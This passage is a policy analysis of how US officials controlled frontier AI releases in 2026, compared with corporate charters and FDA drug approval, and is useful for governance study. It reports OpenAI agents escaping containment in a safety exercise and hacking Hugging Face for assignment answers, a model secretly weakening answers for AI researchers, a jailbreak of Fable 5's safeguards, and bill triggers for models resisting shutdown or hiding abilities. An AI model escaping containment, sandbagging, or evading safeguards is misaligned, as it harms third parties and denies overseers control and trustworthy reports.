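Enforcement varied widely by state. Many trusts had their headquarters in New York, where the attorneys general left most of them alone. The state's 1897 antitrust law required prosecutors to get a court's permission before questioning witnesses, and the attorney general called the law "entirely ineffectual". The American Ice Company was accused in 1900 of monopolizing New York City's ice trade and fought the case for years. The state convicted it in 1909 and expelled it in 1911.

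Lamoreaux finds that enforcement was more persistent in the West, where farmers had more political influence. In 1908 the journalist Herbert Casson reported that states such as Texas, Missouri and Kansas were driving the trusts out. Companies' political influence in their home states seems to explain this pattern better than states' fear that companies might leave, because prosecutions faded most where big companies had the most money tied up in plants and would have found it hardest to move.

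### Did general laws or competition weaken control?

The two explanations apply to different controls. General incorporation took away the legislature's chance to ask whether a particular company should exist and what the public would get in return. The British case suggests this would have happened even without competition between jurisdictions. American legislatures had often wasted that chance, though a conscientious one could have used it.

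Most limits on corporations' size, debt and duration survived for decades under general incorporation laws. The table shows that they disappeared only with the modern statutes, the earliest of which New York passed in 1890. Lamoreaux doubts that competition with New Jersey was the main cause, despite the timing. She thinks it more likely that states were updating their laws for larger businesses. Four of the seven states waited three or four decades after New Jersey's change to rewrite their laws completely. As late as 1903, only six states let corporations own shares in other corporations, and 22 still limited how long a corporation could last.

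These figures show that other states did not rush to copy New Jersey. They are weaker evidence that states kept control over companies, because a large company could avoid its home state's limits by getting a New Jersey charter, even while those limits remained in force. The strict laws might then have applied mainly to small firms that could not afford to incorporate elsewhere.

States tried to close this loophole by regulating companies according to where they did business. By 1897 all seven states in the table required out-of-state corporations to obey the restrictions on what local ones could do. Lamoreaux reads *Paul v. Virginia* very differently from Butler. She emphasizes that the Court let states set conditions for out-of-state corporations, or even exclude them, and that judges interpreted the exception for interstate commerce narrowly. Her reading fits what the states did. Kansas,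 for example, created a board in 1898 to decide which outside corporations could operate there, and in the 1920s the board turned away the Ku Klux Klan, a Georgia corporation.

States also found that they could raise revenue by taxing companies chartered elsewhere, so they did not have to win back the charters. In 1887 and 1888, the Illinois secretary of state collected just over $21,000 in fees of all kinds. In 1905 and 1906, the office collected about $613,000 from Illinois corporations and $90,000 from outside ones. Only 92 of the 581 outside companies that paid had New Jersey charters.

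Competition among states to attract incorporations probably weakened the control of mergers more than anything else. After Ohio won its case against Standard Oil's trust, New Jersey made a similar combination legal in another form. But a New Jersey charter did not protect a company from federal antitrust law. In 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company that combined competing railroads, and in 1911 it ordered the breakup of Standard Oil's holding company.

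Effective control of Standard Oil came almost 30 years after it formed the trust and 22 years after New Jersey broadened its corporation law. The gap between old and new oversight is harder to date in other areas because the replacement came in pieces. *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism* (Novak, 2010) traces the growth of an administrative regulatory state from 1877 to 1932, as an older system of local regulation declined. *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (Novak, 2023) likewise describes public utility regulation as following the decline of controls through charters and the common law.

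The new agencies could supervise a company throughout its life, which legislatures had rarely done after granting a charter. But lawmakers usually created these agencies after harm had become obvious. Congress did not require companies selling shares to the public to disclose their finances until 1933, four years after the stock market crash.

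## The United States government's approval of individual AI models in 2026

At the start of 2026, no American law required developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. By July, federal officials had forced two models off the market and held back a third. Critics with very different politics called this de facto licensing, meaning that developers need official consent in practice even though no law requires it.

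The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme with a classified benchmark. The White House gave agencies until August 1 to design a framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to thirty days, then release it to "trusted partners" whom the developer and officials would choose together. The order set no limit on how long the public would have to wait after that.

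Section 3(c) of the order provides only that section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official later cited the clause as a bar on licensing, but it left agencies any powers they had under other laws. Section 5(c) gave private parties no enforceable rights, so a developer could not use the order to sue if a review ran past thirty days.

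Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. The framework did not exist yet, so Anthropic had no official review to complete. It wrote that it had still tested the safeguards with the American government and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that no tester had found a way to disable them broadly.

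Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way around them, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that every other model it tried, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

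At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the license requirement for foreign users. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models altogether, and that they wanted this result. The article can't prove what officials knew. But one official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, which suggests that the administration was not concerned only about foreign users.

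### How Anthropic regained permission

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

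On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing center had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his first letter.

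Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, help develop a common industry standard, and provide staff and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, and it is unclear whether Lutnick demanded any of it. But a company negotiating for permission has good reason to be generous, just as applicants for British royal charters had to pay what the Crown asked. A general license would instead impose the same obligations on every developer.

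The Center for Data Innovation describes the outcome as a negotiated settlement, with no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It warns that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if disclosing them leads to recalls. The same applies even to outside investors like Amazon, since reporting a problem could reduce the value of their stake.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

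OpenAI had a new model ready in the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The first group had 20 partners.

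OpenAI started the limited preview on June 26. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, adds that the administration did so after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. The company set the broad launch for July 9.

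| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form of the intervention | Binding license requirement | Request |
| Who got access first | Organizations on a government list (Mythos 5 only) | 20 approved partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days after the shutdown (Fable 5) | 13 days after the preview began |

A White House official disputed that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decided when to release their models. This is legally correct, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's product, and OpenAI held its model back until officials were satisfied. In practice, that is hard to distinguish from needing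 approval.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public comment period. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

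The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its two legal grounds, a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick restricted access for foreign nationals from every country, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses worried him. According to Gizmodo, he did not mention cybersecurity.

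It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers it uses to produce them. Mayer Brown notes that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that put remote access to software outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate such access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

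The department could argue that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on large numbers of the original's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the "deemed export" rule, which covers releases to foreigners inside the United States, exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He thought that dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But Lutnick had restricted the models rather than particular answers.

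Anthropic could negotiate, but its formal options were poor. The export regulations let a company appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS and reports to Lutnick. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show something more serious, such as a breach of the statute itself. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, brought such a challenge on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

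Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide. With published criteria, Anthropic would have known most of the answers before releasing the model.

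### The unpublished framework

On August 3, an administration official told reporters that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, but outsiders cannot confirm the exemption or see how the framework defines an open model.

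Officials previewed the framework in August for a selected group of technology companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court for the records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on September 15 that the government had handed over 132 pages with almost everything of substance blacked out. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the framework was still unpublished on October 13, so it was unclear which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

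The government has a good reason to keep part of the approval process secret. A developer that knew the questions on the classified benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold and avoid review. But officials could publish who should apply, how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how to contest it without revealing the questions.

### The government's case for acting quickly

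The government's best argument rests on Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards, and a company that Sacks called highly credible had just reported a failure of those safeguards. If the report was right, anyone with an account might have had much of the capability that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell openly.

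No statute gave officials the power to stop a dangerous release, and Congress could not have passed one in a weekend. An ordinary export rule would have taken months. The letter took effect the same evening, and Lutnick could undo it just as easily. A mistaken shutdown of a few weeks does limited harm compared with an attack on a hospital or a power grid, which cannot be undone.

Officials also described the measure as temporary. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Executive Order 14409 had given agencies until July 2 to start strengthening federal systems, and Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. But the explanation conflicts with the complaint that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak, because no repair by Anthropic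 could have ended a ban that depended on the government's own defenses. If the government did want a repair, Anthropic needed to know how good the repair had to be.

The order also hurt security by cutting off partners who were using Mythos 5 for defense, although Amazon's report concerned Fable's safeguards. The urgency explains why officials acted before holding a hearing, but not why they gave no public reasons in the following weeks. A regulator with emergency powers can stop a product immediately and still be required to give the company a written explanation a few days later.

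### Criticism from left and right

Dean Ball, a policy writer who describes himself as predisposed to sympathize with the administration, objects to the lack of procedure. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he accepts that powerful AI is a political matter and writes that he can't pretend to be mad that developers now need approval. He is bothered that busy officials with little technical background and strong feelings about the company judged the severity of a jailbreak within days.

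Ball thinks politics works better for questions of fairness. Anthropic at first programmed Fable to secretly give weaker answers to people doing advanced AI research, but quickly backed down after public criticism. People could see that this was unfair without running tests, but comparing jailbreaks requires them. Ball therefore wants Congress to pass a law that allows for technical judgment and binds both the government and the industry, as drug law does.

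He also blames Anthropic for releasing Fable without explicit approval when it was already on bad terms with the administration. A reader commented on the essay that it was hard to see what else the company could have done, since even if it had waited for the framework and passed the review, officials might still have acted once somebody found a partial jailbreak. This is a fair reply, and it makes the lack of procedure look worse, because Anthropic had no way to get an approval it could rely on.

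The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about retaliation. It opposes approving AI models before release but considers the informal system worse than formal licensing. Under a statute, officials would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. Without one, they can punish a company with whatever legal tool is available. Cato concludes that developers who skip the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. One case is weak evidence for that, especially since Anthropic had no framework to skip in June. But developers may still cooperate if they think retaliation is merely possible.

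*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects mainly that the president can decide who gets a powerful model, and when, without telling anyone how the decision was made. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It would let the government restrict a model temporarily, provided that officials disclose the decision and courts can review it.

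The trade press has paid more attention to competition. Stan reports the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing the framework. Suppose two developers plan to launch on the same day. One has read the framework and submits its model to the government thirty days before the launch. The other learns only ten days before the launch that its model is covered. If the government takes the full thirty days, the second developer launches at least twenty days late, even if its model is just as safe. This advantage doesn't depend on any official favoring the larger company, and publishing the framework would remove most of it.

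### Documented facts and suspicions

Some of the critics' claims are well documented. The government issued a binding order to Anthropic but made a request to its competitor OpenAI. It had also left GPT-5.5 on the market, although Sacks had described that model as similar in capability to the earlier Mythos and had praised OpenAI for making it widely available. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models.

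The government may have had a legitimate reason to treat the two companies differently, since Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak, while OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and agreed to wait. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation doesn't show that a request alone would normally have been enough.

The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the company was fighting the designation in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and wrote that each passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Ball adds that the company supported Democratic candidates. Outsiders can't easily rule out that Lutnick acted out of hostility, since the Commerce Department never published a technical case that would have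 justified the same order against a friendlier company. But none of this proves hostility, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

Other claims are only fears so far. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the government secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and denies the Democrats the same access. In the other, the president blocks one company's model to help another in which his family has invested. Either would come close to the systematic corruption of the Albany Regency. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports an allegation that the framework could hide corruption, but no evidence that it has. No public evidence shows that a developer paid for approval.

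In New York, investigators could count who had received shares in the Watertown bank. To check for favoritism in the 2026 AI model approvals, investigators would need the lists of approved partners, the names of those the government turned down, and its reasons.

### A thirty-day review and the pace of releases

Developers released models much faster in the fall. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

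If all four Google models had qualified as covered frontier models and each had spent the full thirty days with the government, the reviews would have taken 120 days one after another. To fit them into 49 days, officials would have needed to review two or three models at a time. At 60 staff-days per review, the invented figure used earlier, the four reviews would have taken 240 staff-days. Over 35 working days, that is full-time work for about seven people on one developer's models. The load might have been lighter, because some of the models may have fallen below the threshold or been closely related.

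A thirty-day review need not delay a launch by thirty days, because a developer can submit a nearly finished model and prepare for release during the review. But officials may then be testing something different from what customers will get. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its safeguards, which Amazon's researchers later got around.

Time with trusted partners adds to this delay. If a developer used the full thirty days and then spent 13 days in a limited preview, as GPT-5.6 did, the public would get the model 43 days after the government first received it. A developer could lose its lead in less time than that. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on October 28, and twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which also took first place. Officials who can hold back a model for a month can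 therefore give the developer's competitors a valuable advantage, whether or not they intend to.

It is unclear how the government handled GPT-6, the Gemini 4 models or Fable 5.2. Developers can take part in the framework without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell from a release date whether officials reviewed the model, how long they took or whether they asked for changes. Google at first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, which would fit the framework's stage for trusted partners. But developers also limit releases for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, before the executive order.

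## Approval of each product under a statute

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs one at a time since 1938, under a statutory test and with no limit on the number of approvals. New York's legislature never worked under those conditions, so the FDA's record is the best available evidence on whether individual decisions still lead to favoritism when a statute constrains them.

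### How the statute limits the FDA

Congress passed the 1938 law after more than 100 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had used a poisonous solvent and never tested the mixture. The law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and allowed them to start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. Since 1962, Congress has required companies to prove that a new drug works as well as that it is safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

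Proof of effectiveness means "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA has usually asked for two trials, but since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with confirming evidence.

The statute lists seven grounds for refusal:

- inadequate safety tests
- results that show the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe
- poor manufacturing methods
- too little information to judge safety
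- no substantial evidence that the drug works
- missing patent information
- a false or misleading label

If none of these applies, the FDA must approve the drug. It can't reject a drug on the ground that patients already have enough similar ones, whereas bank regulators after 1935 could turn down a new bank if they thought a town had enough banks. Officials still have a lot of discretion, because no drug is perfectly safe and they have to weigh each drug's risks against its benefits.

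The statute gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, though the two sides often agree to take longer. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund the reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish 90 percent of standard reviews in ten months and of priority reviews in six. If the agency misses a target, the company still cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

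When the FDA decides not to approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. It kept these letters confidential for decades. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases, and found that companies announced nothing in 18 percent of cases and issued announcements that matched none of the FDA's reasons in another 21 percent. The FDA began publishing the letters in 2025. It also publishes its reviews of newly approved drugs, so outsiders can compare how it treated similar applications.

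A company can ask for a formal hearing and then appeal a final refusal to a federal court, which accepts the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Few companies get that far, partly because they will need the same officials to review their next drug. One that did, Vanda Pharmaceuticals, applied in 2018 to market a sleep drug for jet lag, and in August 2025 an appeals court ruled that the FDA had wrongly denied it a hearing. A frontier model would be obsolete long before the end of a process like this, which took almost seven years and led only to more proceedings.

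### Bribery and priority vouchers

In 1989 several FDA employees pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments or gifts from generic drug companies. The test for a generic drug is narrow, since its maker mainly has to show that it contains the same active ingredient as the original and that the body absorbs it in the same way. But officials could still influence how quickly an application moved, and the first generic on the market earns the most before competitors arrive. The manufacturer Mylan suspected that its rivals were getting faster reviews, so it hired private detectives, who searched an official's trash. Mylan then took the evidence to Congress. Investigators also found companies cheating on the test, including Vitarine, which had submitted the brand-name drug in place of its own.

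The statutory test had not prevented this bribery. Congress responded in 1992 by letting the FDA ban people and companies convicted of such offenses from the generic drug business.

Some of the prices companies have paid for a faster drug review are public. Since 2007, Congress has offered vouchers to companies that develop drugs for certain neglected diseases. A company can either sell its voucher or use it to get priority review for another drug. In 2012, Congress added vouchers for drugs that treat rare childhood diseases. One of these vouchers sold for $67.5 million in 2014 and another for $350 million in 2015. Each shortened the target time for a review by about four months.

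In June 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, created a different voucher without new legislation. The FDA promises a decision in one to two months to companies whose products serve "national priorities", such as making drugs in the United States or lowering their prices. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers in November 2025, on the day they announced price agreements with the White House. Democrats in Congress questioned the program's legal basis, and critics objected that political appointees were taking over decisions from career scientists. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's top drug regulator, retired in December after a few weeks in that job, and news outlets reported that he had worried about the program's legality. The dispute continued into 2026.

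The companies got very valuable vouchers from an agency whose statute does not make a drug's price a condition of approval. This is more like the Crown's "asking price" for a charter than a test of safety. Still, lower prices help patients, and there is no public evidence that anyone paid an official for a voucher.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, goes further, arguing that the FDA has ordered extra reviews of some drugs for clearly political reasons and that an equivalent agency for AI would punish companies the administration disliked. The generic drug cases and the vouchers support a narrower conclusion. The binding test seems to have made approval itself hard to sell, so favoritism moved to the order and speed of reviews, which the test does not cover. An AI statute would also need rules for the queue, such as reviewing models in the order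 they arrive and publishing the dates.

### Delay and the harm that review prevents

The best-known success of drug review was keeping thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, when a drug could still go on sale after sixty days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty days each time. About 17 affected children were born in the United States, where the company had already given samples to doctors. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects at first, but she thought the safety data were poor and later worried about nerve damage. The case is a strong example of what an individual reviewer can add, because a rule that listed known dangers would probably have let the drug through.

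Large trials also catch drugs that only seem to work. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that looked promising in mid-stage trials but failed in larger ones, 14 because they did not work, one because it was unsafe, and seven for both reasons.

Approval can miss serious risks. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

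The main drawback of review is delay. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since drug development also became less productive in Britain, though not by as much.

The fees that Congress introduced in 1992 provide better evidence, because they sped up reviews without lowering the standard of proof. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons took at most 56,000, so by these estimates the net gain was at least 84,000. This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from having too few reviewers rather than from individual review itself.

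*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under time pressure approve some drugs they would otherwise have studied longer, and an AI agency with thirty days to make a decision would face the same pressure.

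### The case for reviewing each AI model

The strongest reason to review every model is that capability can jump from one version to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute tested the models without safeguards or active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra starting access, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do to a real company. But if a regulator had licensed OpenAI as a developer after examining GPT-5.6 Sol, the license would also have covered GPT-6 Astra, despite its dangerous new ability.

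This is a reason to test each model, which is a weaker requirement than having an official approve each one. Under a general license, developers could be required to put every new model through the same test. Models that score below a published limit could go ahead, and those that score above it would go to individual review. Full case-by-case approval is better only if reviewers would notice dangers that the test misses, as Kelsey did.

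*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes reviewing models at two points. Before a very large training run, the developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does. Regulators might eventually have to approve these runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some risky biological experiments. Before release, regulators would review independent test results and could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

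Belfield expected the burden to be light because only a few companies could afford frontier training runs, and each would do one or two a year. Google's four releases in seven weeks in 2026 suggest the burden would be heavier than Belfield expected, although several releases can come from one training run.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell find four places where the drug-approval model fits AI badly if lawmakers copy it too simply. They do not reject approval for AI altogether.

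A model is harder to define as a product than a drug, which is a fixed substance at a stated dose for a stated use. A model changes when its developer updates it, when a customer trains it further, or when somebody connects it to new tools, and it is unclear which of these changes makes it a new product. Drug law offers a partial answer by requiring approval for major changes to a drug while letting manufacturers make minor ones and report them later. An AI agency could do the same, but it would have to know which changes are minor, and a small change to a model sometimes has large effects.

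Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about harm. A drug trial gives one group the drug and another a placebo, so researchers can estimate how often the drug causes a given side effect. Nobody can run such a trial for a catastrophe that has never happened. Supporters of approval would instead test for dangerous abilities, as the UK institute does, and require the developer to explain why its safeguards are good enough. Officials would then judge the developer's argument rather than an estimate of harm, which leaves them more discretion than a drug trial does.

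A third problem is that an AI model can harm people who never used it, and may do so before anyone applies to release it. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the company tests it on a few volunteers first. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Approval at release would have come too late to prevent this. Salvador and Belfield both answer this objection by adding a check before training, but that check has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

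The last difficulty is that many companies share the work. One may own the data center, another train the model, and a third build the product. Smith's separate licenses for each activity would deal with this but would require more applications.

Uncertainty about harm seems the most serious of the four. Changing products and shared responsibility make a statute harder to write, and an earlier checkpoint reduces the risk from training. But FDA officials are constrained largely because they have to judge controlled trials. Without an equally good test, an AI agency could follow the FDA's procedures and still decide much as it liked.

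### Proposals for the power to block a model

The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic's chief executive called in June 2026 for regulation that would let the government block the unsafe release of powerful models. Anthropic might benefit from such a law, because it can afford a long review more easily than a new competitor can. But the company still supported that power just after a government decision had shut down its own models.

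Members of Congress have proposed several versions. The table compares the main ones with drug approval.

| | What triggers government action | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Application to sell a drug | FDA | Seven grounds for refusal | 180 days in the statute, often longer | Federal appeals court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Plan to deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department runs tests | No pass mark | None | None |
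| Senate draft | Release of a highly advanced model | Still under negotiation | "Reasonable" precautions | None reported | Federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed kind of incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Action proportionate to the incident | Five days to answer a petition | Federal appeals court |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development | New federal agency | Rules the agency would write | None in the summary | None in the summary |

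In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*. The bill would bar developers from deploying a covered system unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing program and gave the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and weights. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

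The bill sets no pass mark, so a model could apparently do badly on every test and still go on sale. But it does not define when a developer has finished taking part. If an official decided that participation lasts until the tests are complete, slow testing would block a model as effectively as a refusal, and the developer would have no deadline or appeal to rely on. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and predicts that it will become active regulation. The department would have to recommend permanent rules within 360 days, possibly including licenses. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

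The Senate draft of 2026 would explicitly let the government block a model it considered unsafe, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test products. It was unclear what would count as reasonable. Stan noted that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests and had published no text.

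A company could challenge a refusal in federal court, but how much that would help depends on details the negotiators had not settled. If the government has to convince a judge before it can stop a release, a weak government case fails quickly. If the company has to sue while its model stays off the market, the government may win simply because the case takes months.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on July 23 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents, but would not require approval before release. These incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider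 and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

This design leaves most models alone and gives the government a fairly specific list of reasons to act. Its weakness is that the government can act only after an incident. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June would probably not have qualified as one, because it came from testing and caused no known damage. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The bill exempts structured testing, but it defines one form of it as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had escaped from theirs.

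The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, unless the secretary changes the definition. Tern, the imaginary developer with sixty employees, could release a dangerous first model without being covered by the bill.

The most restrictive proposals would apply before training. The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) relies on permits, and in the version that Wilkins described, the new department that grants them would also decide who needs one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office of the bill he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, does not mention permits. It describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new agency has rules and a review process in place. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to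 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which resembles the old suits to revoke a company's charter.

The bill's pause would make the agency's speed extremely important, because every month it took to write its rules would be another month without advanced AI development. Under a normal approval law, by contrast, an agency cannot refuse anyone until it has written its rules.

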